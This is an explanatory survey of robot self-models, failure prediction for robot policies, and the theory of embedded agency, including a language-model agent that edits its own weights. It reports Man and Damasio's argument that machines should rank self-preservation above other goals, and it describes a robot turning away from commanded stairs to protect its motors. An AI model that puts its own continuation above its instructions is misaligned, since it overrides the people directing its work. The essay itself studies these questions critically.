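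The A1's policy receives its motor temperatures as input, but nothing on the robot forecasts them. During training, a simulator predicted them using a model of how heat flows between the 12 motors, the onboard computer and the surrounding air. The model's typical error is about 1.6 °C. It is a self-model of the robot's internal condition, but the designers used it only for training. A robot that ran the model onboard could predict at the start of a climb whether its motors would overheat before it reached the top. Wan and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, a planner that accounts for motor temperatures.

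Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, describe an agent whose networks directly learn the dynamics of its internal state. Its internal levels change constantly, so it has to keep acting to stay near its set points. Yoshida and colleagues' review proposes a mixed case, an agent that knows its own internal dynamics but has to learn about the world, much as people can tell when they will next be hungry without knowing where they will find food. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* suggests that a mortal agent might develop a world model simply by learning to regulate itself, but this is a proposal and not an experimental result.

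An agent can sense and predict a variable without depending on it. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the energy level is a number in memory, and the program that chooses the actions runs just as well at 0 as at 100. An experimenter can end the run when the level gets too low, but that is a rule of the experiment, like the episode endings that DreamerV3 learns to predict. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) sets a stricter condition, vulnerability, under which the internal state must affect the agent's ability to regulate it, as when a starving animal gets too weak to look for food.

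The A1 depends on its motor temperatures, since a hot knee motor loses power and the robot can't keep walking. It depends even more on its battery, because its computer stops when the battery is empty. Qian and colleagues' policy had no battery reading among its inputs and no reward for saving charge. The robot regulated its motor temperatures, which would have stopped it after 7 minutes, but not its battery charge, which ran out after 26. A battery reading alone would not make a robot represent what happens to it when the power fails. Representing that is part of the theoretical problem of a reasoner predicting its own destruction.

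### The argument from vulnerability

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that machines need something of their own at stake. Researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose. Living things have at least one goal of their own, staying alive, which they pursue by regulating their bodies. Man and Damasio conclude that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals. They suggest using soft robotics to build bodies that a machine would have to look after, and they think such a machine could have something equivalent to feelings.

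Designers would still choose the set points, as Qian and colleagues chose 60 °C, but that doesn't settle whether the goals are the designers' or the robot's, because animals don't choose their set points either. Keramati and Gutkin treat animals' set points as a product of evolution. It matters more whether the set point matches a real limit of the body, and for the A1's motors it roughly does.

Another objection is that keeping a variable within limits, even a real temperature, isn't enough for autonomy. *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines an autonomous system as the result of processes that sustain themselves under precarious circumstances. A cell meets this standard because it keeps rebuilding the parts that keep it going. The A1's walking doesn't maintain its motors, and the robot would still exist the next day if it stood still, so it falls short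 of the standard.

The A1's policies learned entirely in simulation, where no motor could burn out, yet they protected the real motors. This is also evidence against the claim that a machine needs real stakes to learn to protect itself, because the behavior came from the penalty. Real vulnerability could still matter for a robot that learns after deployment, since a robot that breaks stops collecting data. A fair test would compare robots with the same reward but different amounts at stake. The A1 experiments also don't bear on whether a machine feels anything, because the policy needs only 12 temperature readings and a penalty.

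Self-preservation can also interfere with the work people want done. The overheating A1 protected its motors by turning away from the stairs, against its command. That may be the right choice on an ordinary delivery, but someone who sends a robot up the stairs of a burning building might rather lose the motors than have it turn back.

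## Robots that predict their own failures

The policy that kept the A1's motors cool could not predict whether the robot would reach the top of the stairs. Predicting that requires a model of the robot's competence. To learn one, a robot needs a record of its past attempts and a way to tell the good ones from the bad, such as a better sensor, a person's judgment, or the outcome of the task.

### A second network that learns where the first one errs

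In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict when a drone's vision system would be wrong. The drone flew through a forest with one forward-facing camera. Its vision software estimated the distance to the trees, and a planner used the estimates to judge which of 78 short paths were clear. On the training flights, the team also used a stereo camera, which measures distance more reliably, to judge the same paths. They scored each image by the fraction of paths that the vision system had judged correctly.

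The second network learned to estimate from the camera images alone how unreliable the vision system would be. When its output rose above 0.5 in flight, the drone left its path and shifted up, down or sideways for three seconds to get a better view. The drone flew more than 1,000 m on average before its pilot had to intervene. The vision software produced its own estimate of uncertainty, but the second network was better at identifying the bad images. With a less accurate method of measuring distance, the built-in estimate did little better than chance.

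*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) predicts where in an image an obstacle-detection error will occur and of what kind. A wheeled robot looked for obstacles with two ordinary cameras, while a depth sensor checked the result. Each image patch got one of four labels, depending on whether the cameras reported an obstacle and whether one was there. A network learned to predict the label from the patch. To estimate the network's uncertainty, Rabiee and Biswas ran it 20 times on each patch, with a random half of the units in two layers switched off each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. Its predictions were right for about 90% of all patches, and for more than 96% after they discarded the least certain 30%. Only one robot in a fleet needs the depth sensor, because the others can use the trained network.

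Vision errors are common, but crashes are rare, so a robot has little data for learning to predict crashes directly. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) splits the prediction in two:

P(failure | image) = sum over kinds of vision error of P(failure | error) × P(error | image)

If a glass door causes a vision error 30% of the time, and that error makes the robot fail 20% of the time, the door adds 6 percentage points to the risk of failure. The robot can learn the 30% figure from everyday vision errors that did no damage.

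### Learning when to ask for help

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that uses a person's approvals and overrides to learn how far it can act alone. It combines three models. The domain model gives the effects and costs of the robot's actions. The autonomy model lists the levels of independence and which of them the robot may use in each situation. The human feedback model holds the probability that a person will approve, refuse or override an action, the cost to that person, and what happens when the person takes over.

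Suppose a delivery robot reaches a blue door. Opening it costs the robot 1 unit and would cost a person 5. Answering a request costs the person 2, and watching the robot costs 1. From experience, the robot expects the person to approve 90% of the time and override it 10% of the time. If the person refuses, they open the door themselves.

| Level | Predicted result | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0: a person does it | The person's result | 5 |
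| 1: the robot asks first | The robot's result if approved; no change if refused | 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.4 |
| 2: a person watches | The robot's result, or the person's after an override | 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.4 |
| 3: the robot acts alone | The robot's result | 1 |

If the robot may use only levels 0 and 1, it asks a person for approval. But at a red door, where people approve only 10% of requests, asking has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.6, so the robot leaves the door to a person. The robot needs a person's permission to try a level it isn't yet allowed to use.

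That restriction is essential because level 3 also has a cost of 1 at the red door. The prediction for acting alone comes only from the domain model, which may not represent the reason people refuse.

In a simulated campus, the robot requested approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it performed 87.5% of actions alone and left the rest to a person.

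Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the robot knew the feedback probabilities exactly. They point out that this depends on the person as well as the robot, so a robot whose supervisor underestimates it will stay at a low level. They also describe a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell the two apart. Sensible feedback then looks random to the robot, so it settles on a cautious level for both.

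### Splitting confidence into factors

A robot may have low confidence because its task is hard or because it planned badly. Factorized machine self-confidence gives each cause its own score. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists five factors: the likely outcome, the quality of the planning algorithm's solution, the quality of the model, how well the robot's goals match its user's, and past experience. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), each score runs from no confidence to complete confidence, and the robot computes it without an expert rating every situation beforehand.

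A delivery robot might have an excellent route through a corridor so crowded that the robot will probably be late. It would have a low outcome score despite a high solution score, so more planning wouldn't help. The 2024 overview gives methods for computing both scores, partly by simulating the robot's behavior, so the outcome score is only as accurate as the simulation's model.

### What a 90% chance should mean

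A confidence estimate is calibrated if the robot succeeds in 90% of the cases where it predicts a 90% chance of success, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose the one-joint arm makes 100 reaches. For 50 of them its program predicts a 90% chance of landing within 2 cm of the target, and 35 do. For the other 50 it predicts 60%, and 30 do. The expected calibration error is the average gap between prediction and result, weighted by the number of cases:

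0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10

The program could remove this error by predicting 70% instead of 90%. It would also be perfectly calibrated if it predicted 65% for every reach, because 65 of the 100 succeeded, but that would be useless for deciding which reaches to attempt. A good estimate also has to separate likely successes from likely failures.

Raw estimates from neural networks are often badly calibrated. In the tests in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023), two standard methods predicted almost no failures when they were left uncalibrated. One was the method of switching off units that Rabiee and Biswas used. The other measured disagreement among several networks, much as the starfish robot's program compared its candidate bodies.

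*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) was the first study of how well these models' confidence matches their actual success rate. To reduce the mismatch they found, Zollo and Zemel combined the model's confidence over several wordings of an instruction and fitted a separate correction curve to each part of the action. *VLAConf* (2026) instead estimates the chance of success from the model's internal activations.

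### Failure detectors for general-purpose policies

Vision-language-action models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025). SAFE is a small network that uses the model's internal activations to produce a failure score at every step. It learns from successful and failed runs, and every step of a failed run is labeled "failure", even the steps before anything went wrong.

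The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. Averaged over four simulated tests, SAFE scored 81 on tasks it had trained on and 78 on new ones. On a real arm with 13 tasks, it scored 87 on familiar tasks but only 64 on new ones, which was still better than the rival methods.

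In one of the simulated tests, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the arm had hardly moved, so it was probably responding to a hard scene or task rather than a mistake in progress.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, argue that labeling a whole run as a failure teaches the detector to treat the run's normal behavior as bad. They marked the moment of failure only in the 15% of runs where their detector was least certain. Trained on three tasks and tested on seven new ones, their best detector scored 82 for the policy π0, compared with 68 for SAFE. For another policy, OpenVLA, both detectors scored close to chance. At its most accurate setting, the new detector raised its alarm, on average, before the moment people had marked.

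SAFE had scored 73 on new tasks with both policies after training on seven tasks. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests a detector needs a broad range of training tasks.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, labeled the steps before a failure as "failure" and discarded the steps after it, because a detector trained on what a run looks like after it fails will raise its alarm too late. They counted an alarm only if it came at or before the failure, and scored detectors by the share of failures caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at best.

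| New tasks | Podolinsky and colleagues: familiar / new | SAFE: familiar / new | Distance from past runs: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, simulated | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 69.6 / 30.6 |
| New combination, simulated | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 |
| New skill, simulated | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
| New task, real arm | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 43.0 / 19.6 |

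The method in the last column compares the model's activations with those from earlier successes and failures. It was the best of the three on familiar tasks in two of the simulated settings, but worse than guessing on new skills. On the real arm, no method gave much early warning of failure on a new task.

The measure also doesn't distinguish an alarm 0.4 seconds before a failure from one ten seconds before, although the robot can do much more with the earlier alarm. In a demonstration, Podolinsky and colleagues paused an arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom and moved it into a better position, and the policy then completed the grasp. They did not measure how often such corrections work.

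### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Designers have to choose the failure score at which the robot raises an alarm, because the score is not a probability. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using successful runs that the detector did not train on. Suppose there are 19 such runs and the designers will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. They take the highest score from each run and set the threshold at the 18th smallest of these 19 values. If a new successful run comes from the same mix of conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the two highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%.

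The calculation doesn't depend on how good the detector is. A detector that produced random numbers would get the same guarantee, because the guarantee covers only successful runs and doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

The 10% is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of the 19 runs, so the true rate can be higher in a single repetition. Podolinsky and colleagues found that this kind of threshold met its false-alarm target on familiar tasks in 57–71% of runs of their experiment, about as often as the mathematics implies. On new tasks, it met the target in at most 21% of runs, because the new runs no longer came from the same mix.

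Their alternative, Learn-then-Test, tests each possible threshold against limits on both false alarms and missed failures. With 90% confidence, every threshold it accepts meets both limits under familiar conditions. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. When it returned one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, where the guarantee does not apply, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases.

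With limits on both kinds of error, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is right. If F is the share of runs that fail,

P(failure | alarm) = F × detection rate / [F × detection rate + (1 − F) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 20% of successes. If half of all runs fail, 80% of its alarms are right, but if only 5% fail, 17% are. The same detector's alarms therefore become less reliable as the policy improves. Podolinsky and colleagues guarantee that 58–71% of alarms are right on familiar tasks, but about 58% of all runs in that dataset failed, so the lower end is no better than raising an alarm on every run.

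### Failing in the same conditions

A detector that predicts failure from a policy's activations depends on the same camera and learned features as the policy. If unusual lighting makes an empty gripper look full, the policy will continue the task, and its activations may resemble those of a successful run. In that case, the detector will report low risk even though the gripper is empty.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to prepare the detector for such changes by adding clutter, new objects or reworded instructions to some of the runs used for training and for setting thresholds. On a real arm in changed conditions, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so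 the improved detector still did worse than this baseline for the first policy.

Another approach treats unfamiliar situations as a warning of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure. The SAFE paper objects that a general-purpose robot often meets new situations that it handles well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore looks for unfamiliar images together with uncertain actions, but only in policies trained for a single task. *Foresight* (2026) uses the internal states of a separate world model, so it does not depend on the policy's features, but it still depends on what the sensors can see.

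The drone's second network flagged open ground, which it had not seen in training, so a failure predictor can sometimes work in unfamiliar conditions. But its training doesn't guarantee this. An independent check, such as a depth sensor or a person, fails under different conditions.

### Deciding when to stop planning

A robot can also predict how much further computing will improve its answer. Many path planners are anytime algorithms, which always have an answer ready and improve it with more time. Metareasoning is deciding how long to let them run. It relies on a performance profile, which gives the answer's quality as a function of computing time.

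Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s and its planner's best path gets shorter like this:

| Planning time | Best path | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 m | 21 s |
| 2 s | 16 m | 18 s |
| 3 s | 14.5 m | 17.5 s |
| 4 s | 14 m | 18 s |

The robot should stop planning after 3 seconds, because a fourth would save only half a second of driving. In practice, it doesn't know the later rows yet. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) describes a method that learns to predict them from the planner's runs on many training problems. This is hard because progress comes in jumps. The path may stay 20 m long for several seconds until the planner happens to find a way around the other side of an obstacle, so a rule that stops as soon as progress stalls will often stop too early.

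Dividing computing time among several problems is hard even with perfect profiles. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company that has until its trucks leave to improve its delivery routes in three cities. Even if the company knows exactly how much each minute of computing would save in each city, finding the best way to divide the minutes is computationally hard.

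A performance profile is a model of the robot's own computation, but it only relates computing time to the quality of the answer. It doesn't represent the planner's steps or explain why progress has stalled. Like Remote Agent's estimate of its planning time, it assumes that the planner keeps running. It also leaves out the time the robot spends deciding whether to stop.

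## What the self-models leave out: a reasoner inside its own world

A performance profile predicts how much a planner will gain from another second of computing, but not what happens if the computer overheats. The other self-models have similar gaps. The program that fits each model to data and uses it is a physical thing that can change or break, but the model almost never represents it that way. Naturalized induction is the theoretical problem of how a reasoner could learn without this gap.

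### Prediction through a slit

The theory starts from a problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. As Soares presents it, an agent receives one bit per turn from an environment that doesn't contain the agent, and has to predict the next bit. Every computer program that could print such a stream is a hypothesis. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. After each bit, the agent discards every program that would have printed something else and uses the weights of the rest to predict the next bit. Solomonoff showed that these predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment.

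In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the problem to an idealized agent called AIXI, which also acts and collects rewards. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print observations and rewards. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Soares compares the arrangement to a barrier with two slits, one for sensory information and one for motor signals. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, whom the game can affect only through the screen.

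AIXI would need unlimited computing power, but a version with limited computation still couldn't model a world that contains it. If a predictor considers 1,000 programs and runs each for up to a million steps per turn, it takes about a billion steps per turn itself. Simulating any world that contains the predictor takes at least as many. None of its hypotheses can run for more than a million steps per turn, so it assigns zero probability to every world that contains it.

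Soares lists three open questions about a predictor inside its own world: which worlds could contain a given program, which of those worlds should start with more weight, and how a theory should score predictions when the world can alter the predictor. The writing on these questions implies at least five requirements for a naturalized reasoner, and for each requirement there is a machine that partly meets it.

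### Hypotheses about a world

AIXI receives its reward as one of its sensor readings, and Soares argues that this makes the reward a poor stand-in for real goals. An agent rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces could do well by putting a photograph in front of the camera. To reward real smiles, a designer would have to look inside one of the agent's hypotheses and find the part that represents people. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs predicted readings, and nothing in it labels that part. Soares calls the problem of finding it ontology identification.

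The starfish robot comes closest to meeting this requirement, because each of its hypotheses was a body in a physics simulator. Its program could search for gaits that would move the robot forward, although no sensor measured how far it travelled. The distance function that Chen, Kwiatkowski and their co-workers trained similarly puts a robot arm and the obstacles in the same space, so a planner can predict a collision before any sensor registers one.

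These hypotheses have identifiable parts because the designers chose them in advance. Soares points out that scientists once thought physics was Newtonian, so a general reasoner shouldn't depend on its designers' physics being right. Dreamer's world model assumes much less, but finding the robot in its learned representation requires training a probe.

Neither the starfish robot's simulator nor the arm's distance function includes the computer. If a simulated rock hit the starfish robot's simulated body, the body might fall over, but the program would go on planning as before.

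### A learned link between events and readings

A hypothesis about a world also needs a rule for which readings the world would produce. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* calls such a rule a bridge hypothesis if the reasoner can revise it. The post's example is an imaginary program, Cai, that receives a sequence of colors. Cai assumes that it is the center tile in a three-by-three grid of white, gray and black tiles, and that the colors show its four neighbors.

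One of Cai's hypotheses always translates each shade into the same color, but needs complicated laws for how the tiles change. Another has a simple law, but under it a gray tile to the north looks black. Both fit the colors so far but predict different colors later.

The same choice arose with the one-joint arm, where a low reading could come from a shortened arm or a slipped angle sensor. A program that can't revise the link between angle and reading has to attribute the low reading to the arm. Bensinger favors letting a reasoner learn its bridges because designers are never completely certain how a machine's readings arise, and because the hardware may change.

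The humanoids of Lu, Lan and their co-workers meet part of this requirement because their calibration learns an offset for every joint sensor in the leg. Livingstone went further in one respect by treating each switch sensor as a part that could fail, so a strange reading could be due to a faulty sensor.

A bridge can also connect two senses. Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* gives the example of a reasoner that sees yellow whenever it tastes a particular chemical. The humanoid that picks out its own outline in a picture learned a bridge between joint angles and images, but an identical robot moving in step could also fit that bridge.

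All of these links end before the reading reaches the reasoner. Livingstone's model included faulty sensors but not the software that delivered their readings, so Livingstone couldn't trace a wrong estimate to a lost message. The designers also fixed the form of each link, so Lu's calibration can learn that a sensor is off by two degrees, but not that its cable sometimes delivers the previous reading.

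Bensinger would also let a reasoner learn from measurements of itself. If it measures how much memory it is using, for example, it has evidence that the world contains a computer with at least that much memory. Failure detectors such as SAFE read a policy's internal activations, but they use them to predict whether the task will fail, not to infer what is running the policy.

### The reasoner's own computation

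Soares describes a game that AIXI's framework can't represent. A box gives a player one prize, or all ten if the player can crack it with a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the player's computer gives off too much heat. A planner that treats its action as a free input would value cracking the box at ten prizes and not cracking it at one. It would start calculating and lose everything, because the heat comes from the calculation rather than the action it chooses.

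A planner that models its own computer might calculate in short bursts and let the machine cool in between. Soares notes that whether any program could crack the box without overheating the computer depends on the particular hardware.

Robots have pieces of such a model. A performance profile covers how long thinking takes, but not the heat it produces. The thermal model that Qian, Wan and their colleagues used for the A1 includes the onboard computer, but the model exists only in the training simulator, so the policy running on that computer can't use it. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a formal framework in which the agent's state includes its memory, its policy's parameters and its world model, and in which computing and learning use resources. It still represents the agent's state and the environment's state as two separate variables.

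The system that comes closest is a language-model agent that edits its own network. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, gave a model with 27 billion parameters tasks in a household that exists only as text, such as finding an alarm clock and taking it to a lamp. Between periods of work, which the paper calls nights, the agent does the following:

1. It reads the record of its practice tasks. On the night that produced the one lasting change, 1,366 of 4,418 steps had ended without an action, because the agent's reasoning reached the length limit first.
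2. It looks for the cause in its hidden states, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. It found a direction in them that separated concise replies from replies that were cut off.
3. It writes a few lines of code that change its weights. Here, the code changed one table of weights in an early layer.
4. It compares the edited network with the unedited one on the same practice tasks, which it did 13 times that night.
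5. It keeps the edit only if the improvement holds on 256 practice tasks set aside beforehand.

On new tasks, the edited agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the unedited one, and the share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. Fan and colleagues describe this as continual self-improvement, but the agent kept an edit on only one of four nights. That edit lasted through two more nights, which is not yet evidence that improvements accumulate.

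Still, the agent formed a hypothesis about its own computation, changed that computation, and measured the effect, which none of the robots did. But the household and the network it studies remain unconnected. The household contains the alarm clock but no computer running the agent, so nothing that happens there can damage the network. At night, the agent studies the network but not the machine that runs it.

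A smaller version of the model, with 9 billion parameters, showed this second gap. It could write code to edit its weights, but it was wrong about how a request would reach the program that ran the tests. It wrote its request into a variable, then paused to wait for results that could not arrive. Its edit later failed the final check, which is part of the experimental procedure and runs whether or not the agent asks for it.

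### A world too large to model exactly

Bayesian learning usually assumes that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses, which Demski and Garrabrant call realizability. Without it, beliefs can swing back and forth forever. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60%, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, ten more heads than tails is a common result, and it moves the learner from even odds to about 58 to 1 for a false hypothesis. Later tosses can make it just as confident in the other hypothesis.

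Estimates can also settle on a wrong value, as when the one-joint arm's program fitted a length of 0.45 m to an arm with a slipped sensor. A bigger memory can't solve this problem for a reasoner inside its world, because the memory is also part of the world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) builds this limit into its definition of an agent as something the environment's own dynamics simulate. The environment therefore always has more capacity than the agent, and the designers don't have to choose a memory limit.

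Every robot's model leaves out most of the world, so the robot needs a sound way to choose what to leave out. Lamb et al.'s AC-State algorithm comes closest to providing one, since they proved that it keeps exactly the part of the state that the agent controls. But the proof assumes that the discarded part evolves independently of the agent's actions, and that the agent can always get back to any state. Both assumptions fail if the algorithm leaves out the robot's own computer, which heats up as it computes and can burn out.

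Livingstone instead had an "unknown" mode to allow for faults that nobody had described. Because that mode fits any reading, it predicts nothing.

### The end of the reasoner

A standard example in this literature is an anvil that falls on the machine's computer. In the discussion under Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), one commenter argued that an ordinary agent can represent this outcome as a state from which it can never gain reward again. The commenter said the hard part is learning about such states, since the agent can't try them out and so needs prior knowledge or supervision.

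Bensinger agreed that such an agent can represent its destruction, but replied that predicting death is only part of the problem. A naturalized reasoner should be able to learn anything useful about the physical conditions its computation depends on.

DreamerV3 predicts whether an episode will continue, which closely matches the commenter's proposal because a predicted ending removes all later reward from the calculation. But its training data comes from a program that keeps running after each episode ends and starts the next one. A robot whose only computer has been crushed can't add that event to its training data. The A1's temperature-aware policy avoided this problem because it was trained in simulation, where the designers set the temperature limit and no motor could burn out.

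A full-body model could also predict where the anvil will land. But because it represents only shapes, it treats a blow to the computer's housing like a blow to a foot. A designer could add a rule that any hard impact on the housing ends the episode, which would be enough for many robots. That rule would link the robot's computation to a place on its body, but the robot didn't learn the link and can't correct it. If a mechanic moved the computer, the rule would protect the wrong place.

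### Agents that predict their own actions

In most of the machines' models, the action is a free input. Two theoretical papers from 2025 examine what changes when a reasoner predicts its own actions along with its observations.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs that print the whole record, including the agent's actions. But none of these programs can carry out the calculation needed to choose AIXI's actions.

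Wyeth and Hutter found that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, one that sends back whatever bit the agent has just chosen. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reply never settles at 1. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

Part of the problem is that some hypotheses stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 fixes the predictions in every deterministic environment. It is still an open question whether this also helps when the environment's replies are partly random.

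Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call a hypothesis a universe if it predicts both the agent's actions and its observations. After the agent acts, it updates its belief in each universe:

P(universe | record, action) = P(universe | record) × P(action | universe, record) / P(action | record)

The agent's own action therefore becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two robots of the same make each decide whether to help the other. Each gets 3 points if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. One of the robots thinks it is equally likely to be in a universe where robots of its make help 90% of the time or one where they help 10% of the time.

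| | Chance that the other robot helps | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Own action counts as evidence: help | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 2.46 |
| Own action counts as evidence: don't help | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 1.72 |
| Action is a free input: help | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Action is a free input: don't help | 0.5 | 3 |

The two ways of calculating recommend opposite actions. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a choice should count as evidence about things it doesn't cause. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should when the agent is part of the world it models, because its choice is also an event in that world.

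Dreamer 4 blocks a link of this kind by design, because a player's task would have been accurate evidence about what happens in the recordings but misleading for choosing actions. Counting one's own intentions as evidence can therefore also make planning worse, at least in a model trained on other players' choices.

Predicting one's own actions causes another difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will take the five, calculating the expected value of taking the ten requires dividing by a probability of zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every possible record a nonzero probability.

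When planning, though, their ideal agent ignores its predictions of its own actions and compares all possible policies, while still treating each action as evidence about which universe it is in. A more practical version looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and uses its self-model to predict what it will do afterward, but it does not always converge to the best response to its own beliefs.

The agent can also trap itself. If it believes that departing from its habits is a sign of living in a terrible universe, it will never depart from them and never find out that the belief is false.

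The guarantees also require the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement with an idealized oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. No ordinary computer can reproduce it. They suggest that large networks trained to predict both actions and observations are a practical counterpart, but whether such training can approximate the theory is an open question. They also explicitly exclude policies that the agent or the environment alters, so the theory doesn't cover an anvil that damages the agent or an agent that edits its own weights.

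### Whether the boundary only moves inward

These comparisons suggest that learned self-models move the boundary of what a machine can model inward, from its skin to its controller, but don't remove it. A map of obstacles covers only what lies outside the skin. Models of the limbs, their weight and their motors' temperature add the body but still omit the program that issues the commands. Sutton and Barto's textbook had already drawn the line between agent and environment at the controller.

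The thesis describes the walking robots and the arms well, but "to the controller" is too strong as a general claim. A failure detector predicts when the controller will fail, and a performance profile predicts how well its planner will do. Fan and colleagues' agent is a clear counterexample because it tested a hypothesis about its own weights. Meulemans and colleagues' agent predicts its own choices, but only in theory.

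A weaker version of the thesis still holds. In each case, a program fits, tests or consults the model, and the machine has no model of that program as a physical object. For example, a failure detector doesn't predict its own failures, and the 27-billion-parameter agent didn't study the software that ran its nightly tests.

No agent can hold a complete model of itself, so every self-model must leave something out, but it doesn't always have to be the same part. The commenter under *Bridge Collapse* points out that people begin with an intuitive split between mind and body and later learn that drugs and injuries change their thinking. Someone who knows very little about neurons can still suspect that a medicine is affecting their judgment. The one-joint arm's program can't infer that its memory is corrupting L, however much data it collects, because none of its hypotheses include the memory.

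### Whether the gap matters

Engineers have a strong argument that control needs only a model of the body. A planner has to compare actions it won't take, so its model must treat the action as a free input. Errors in the model matter less when a camera or joint sensor corrects the movement at every step, as it did for the soft wrist that Li and his co-workers tilted with weights. The Intelligent Trial and Error algorithm even found new gaits for damaged robots without identifying the damage.

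Engineers can also guard against a frozen program from outside, as they did on Deep Space 1, without the program having to understand itself.

The commenter argued more generally that a smart enough agent will learn a model of itself if one would help it predict its observations. This holds only if the agent's hypothesis space contains such a model and the agent survives long enough to collect the evidence. The arm with the slipped sensor failed the first condition because its hypothesis space lacked one parameter.

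The theorists answer that this reply covers only machines whose reasoning stays intact. Deep Space 1's deadlock occurred in its reasoning software, and a model of every valve didn't help. The problem grows when a machine can alter its own reasoning. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a self-edit can change which hypotheses an agent can learn, and an edit that improves performance now can damage the agent's ability to learn later.

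Suppose the one-joint arm's program could estimate a sensor offset and found that the offset had been zero for a year. Deleting the offset from the program would make every calculation faster with no loss of accuracy. But when the sensor later slipped, the program would wrongly conclude that the arm had shrunk, and more readings wouldn't correct the error. The deletion would still have passed a test of current accuracy. The checks in Fan and colleagues' experiment were also tests of current performance, measuring how well the agent did its tasks but not how well it could still learn.

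*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers agents whose changes to themselves affect how they generate later changes, but it assumes that the tasks users bring don't depend on the agent. People may give a more reliable household robot harder chores, so after improving, the robot would face different tasks from the ones it had tested itself on.

Soares doesn't claim that anyone could run a solution, which would be impractical at best and almost certainly uncomputable. He thinks it would give engineers a standard for judging practical programs, as Solomonoff's work did for prediction. The engineers' reply is convincing for a robot whose control program never changes and whose designers can shut it down, but much weaker for a machine that edits its own learning program, because a mistake can also disable the means of detecting it. For now, a practical safeguard is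 a final test on tasks withheld from the agent while it works on its edit, as Fan and colleagues used.
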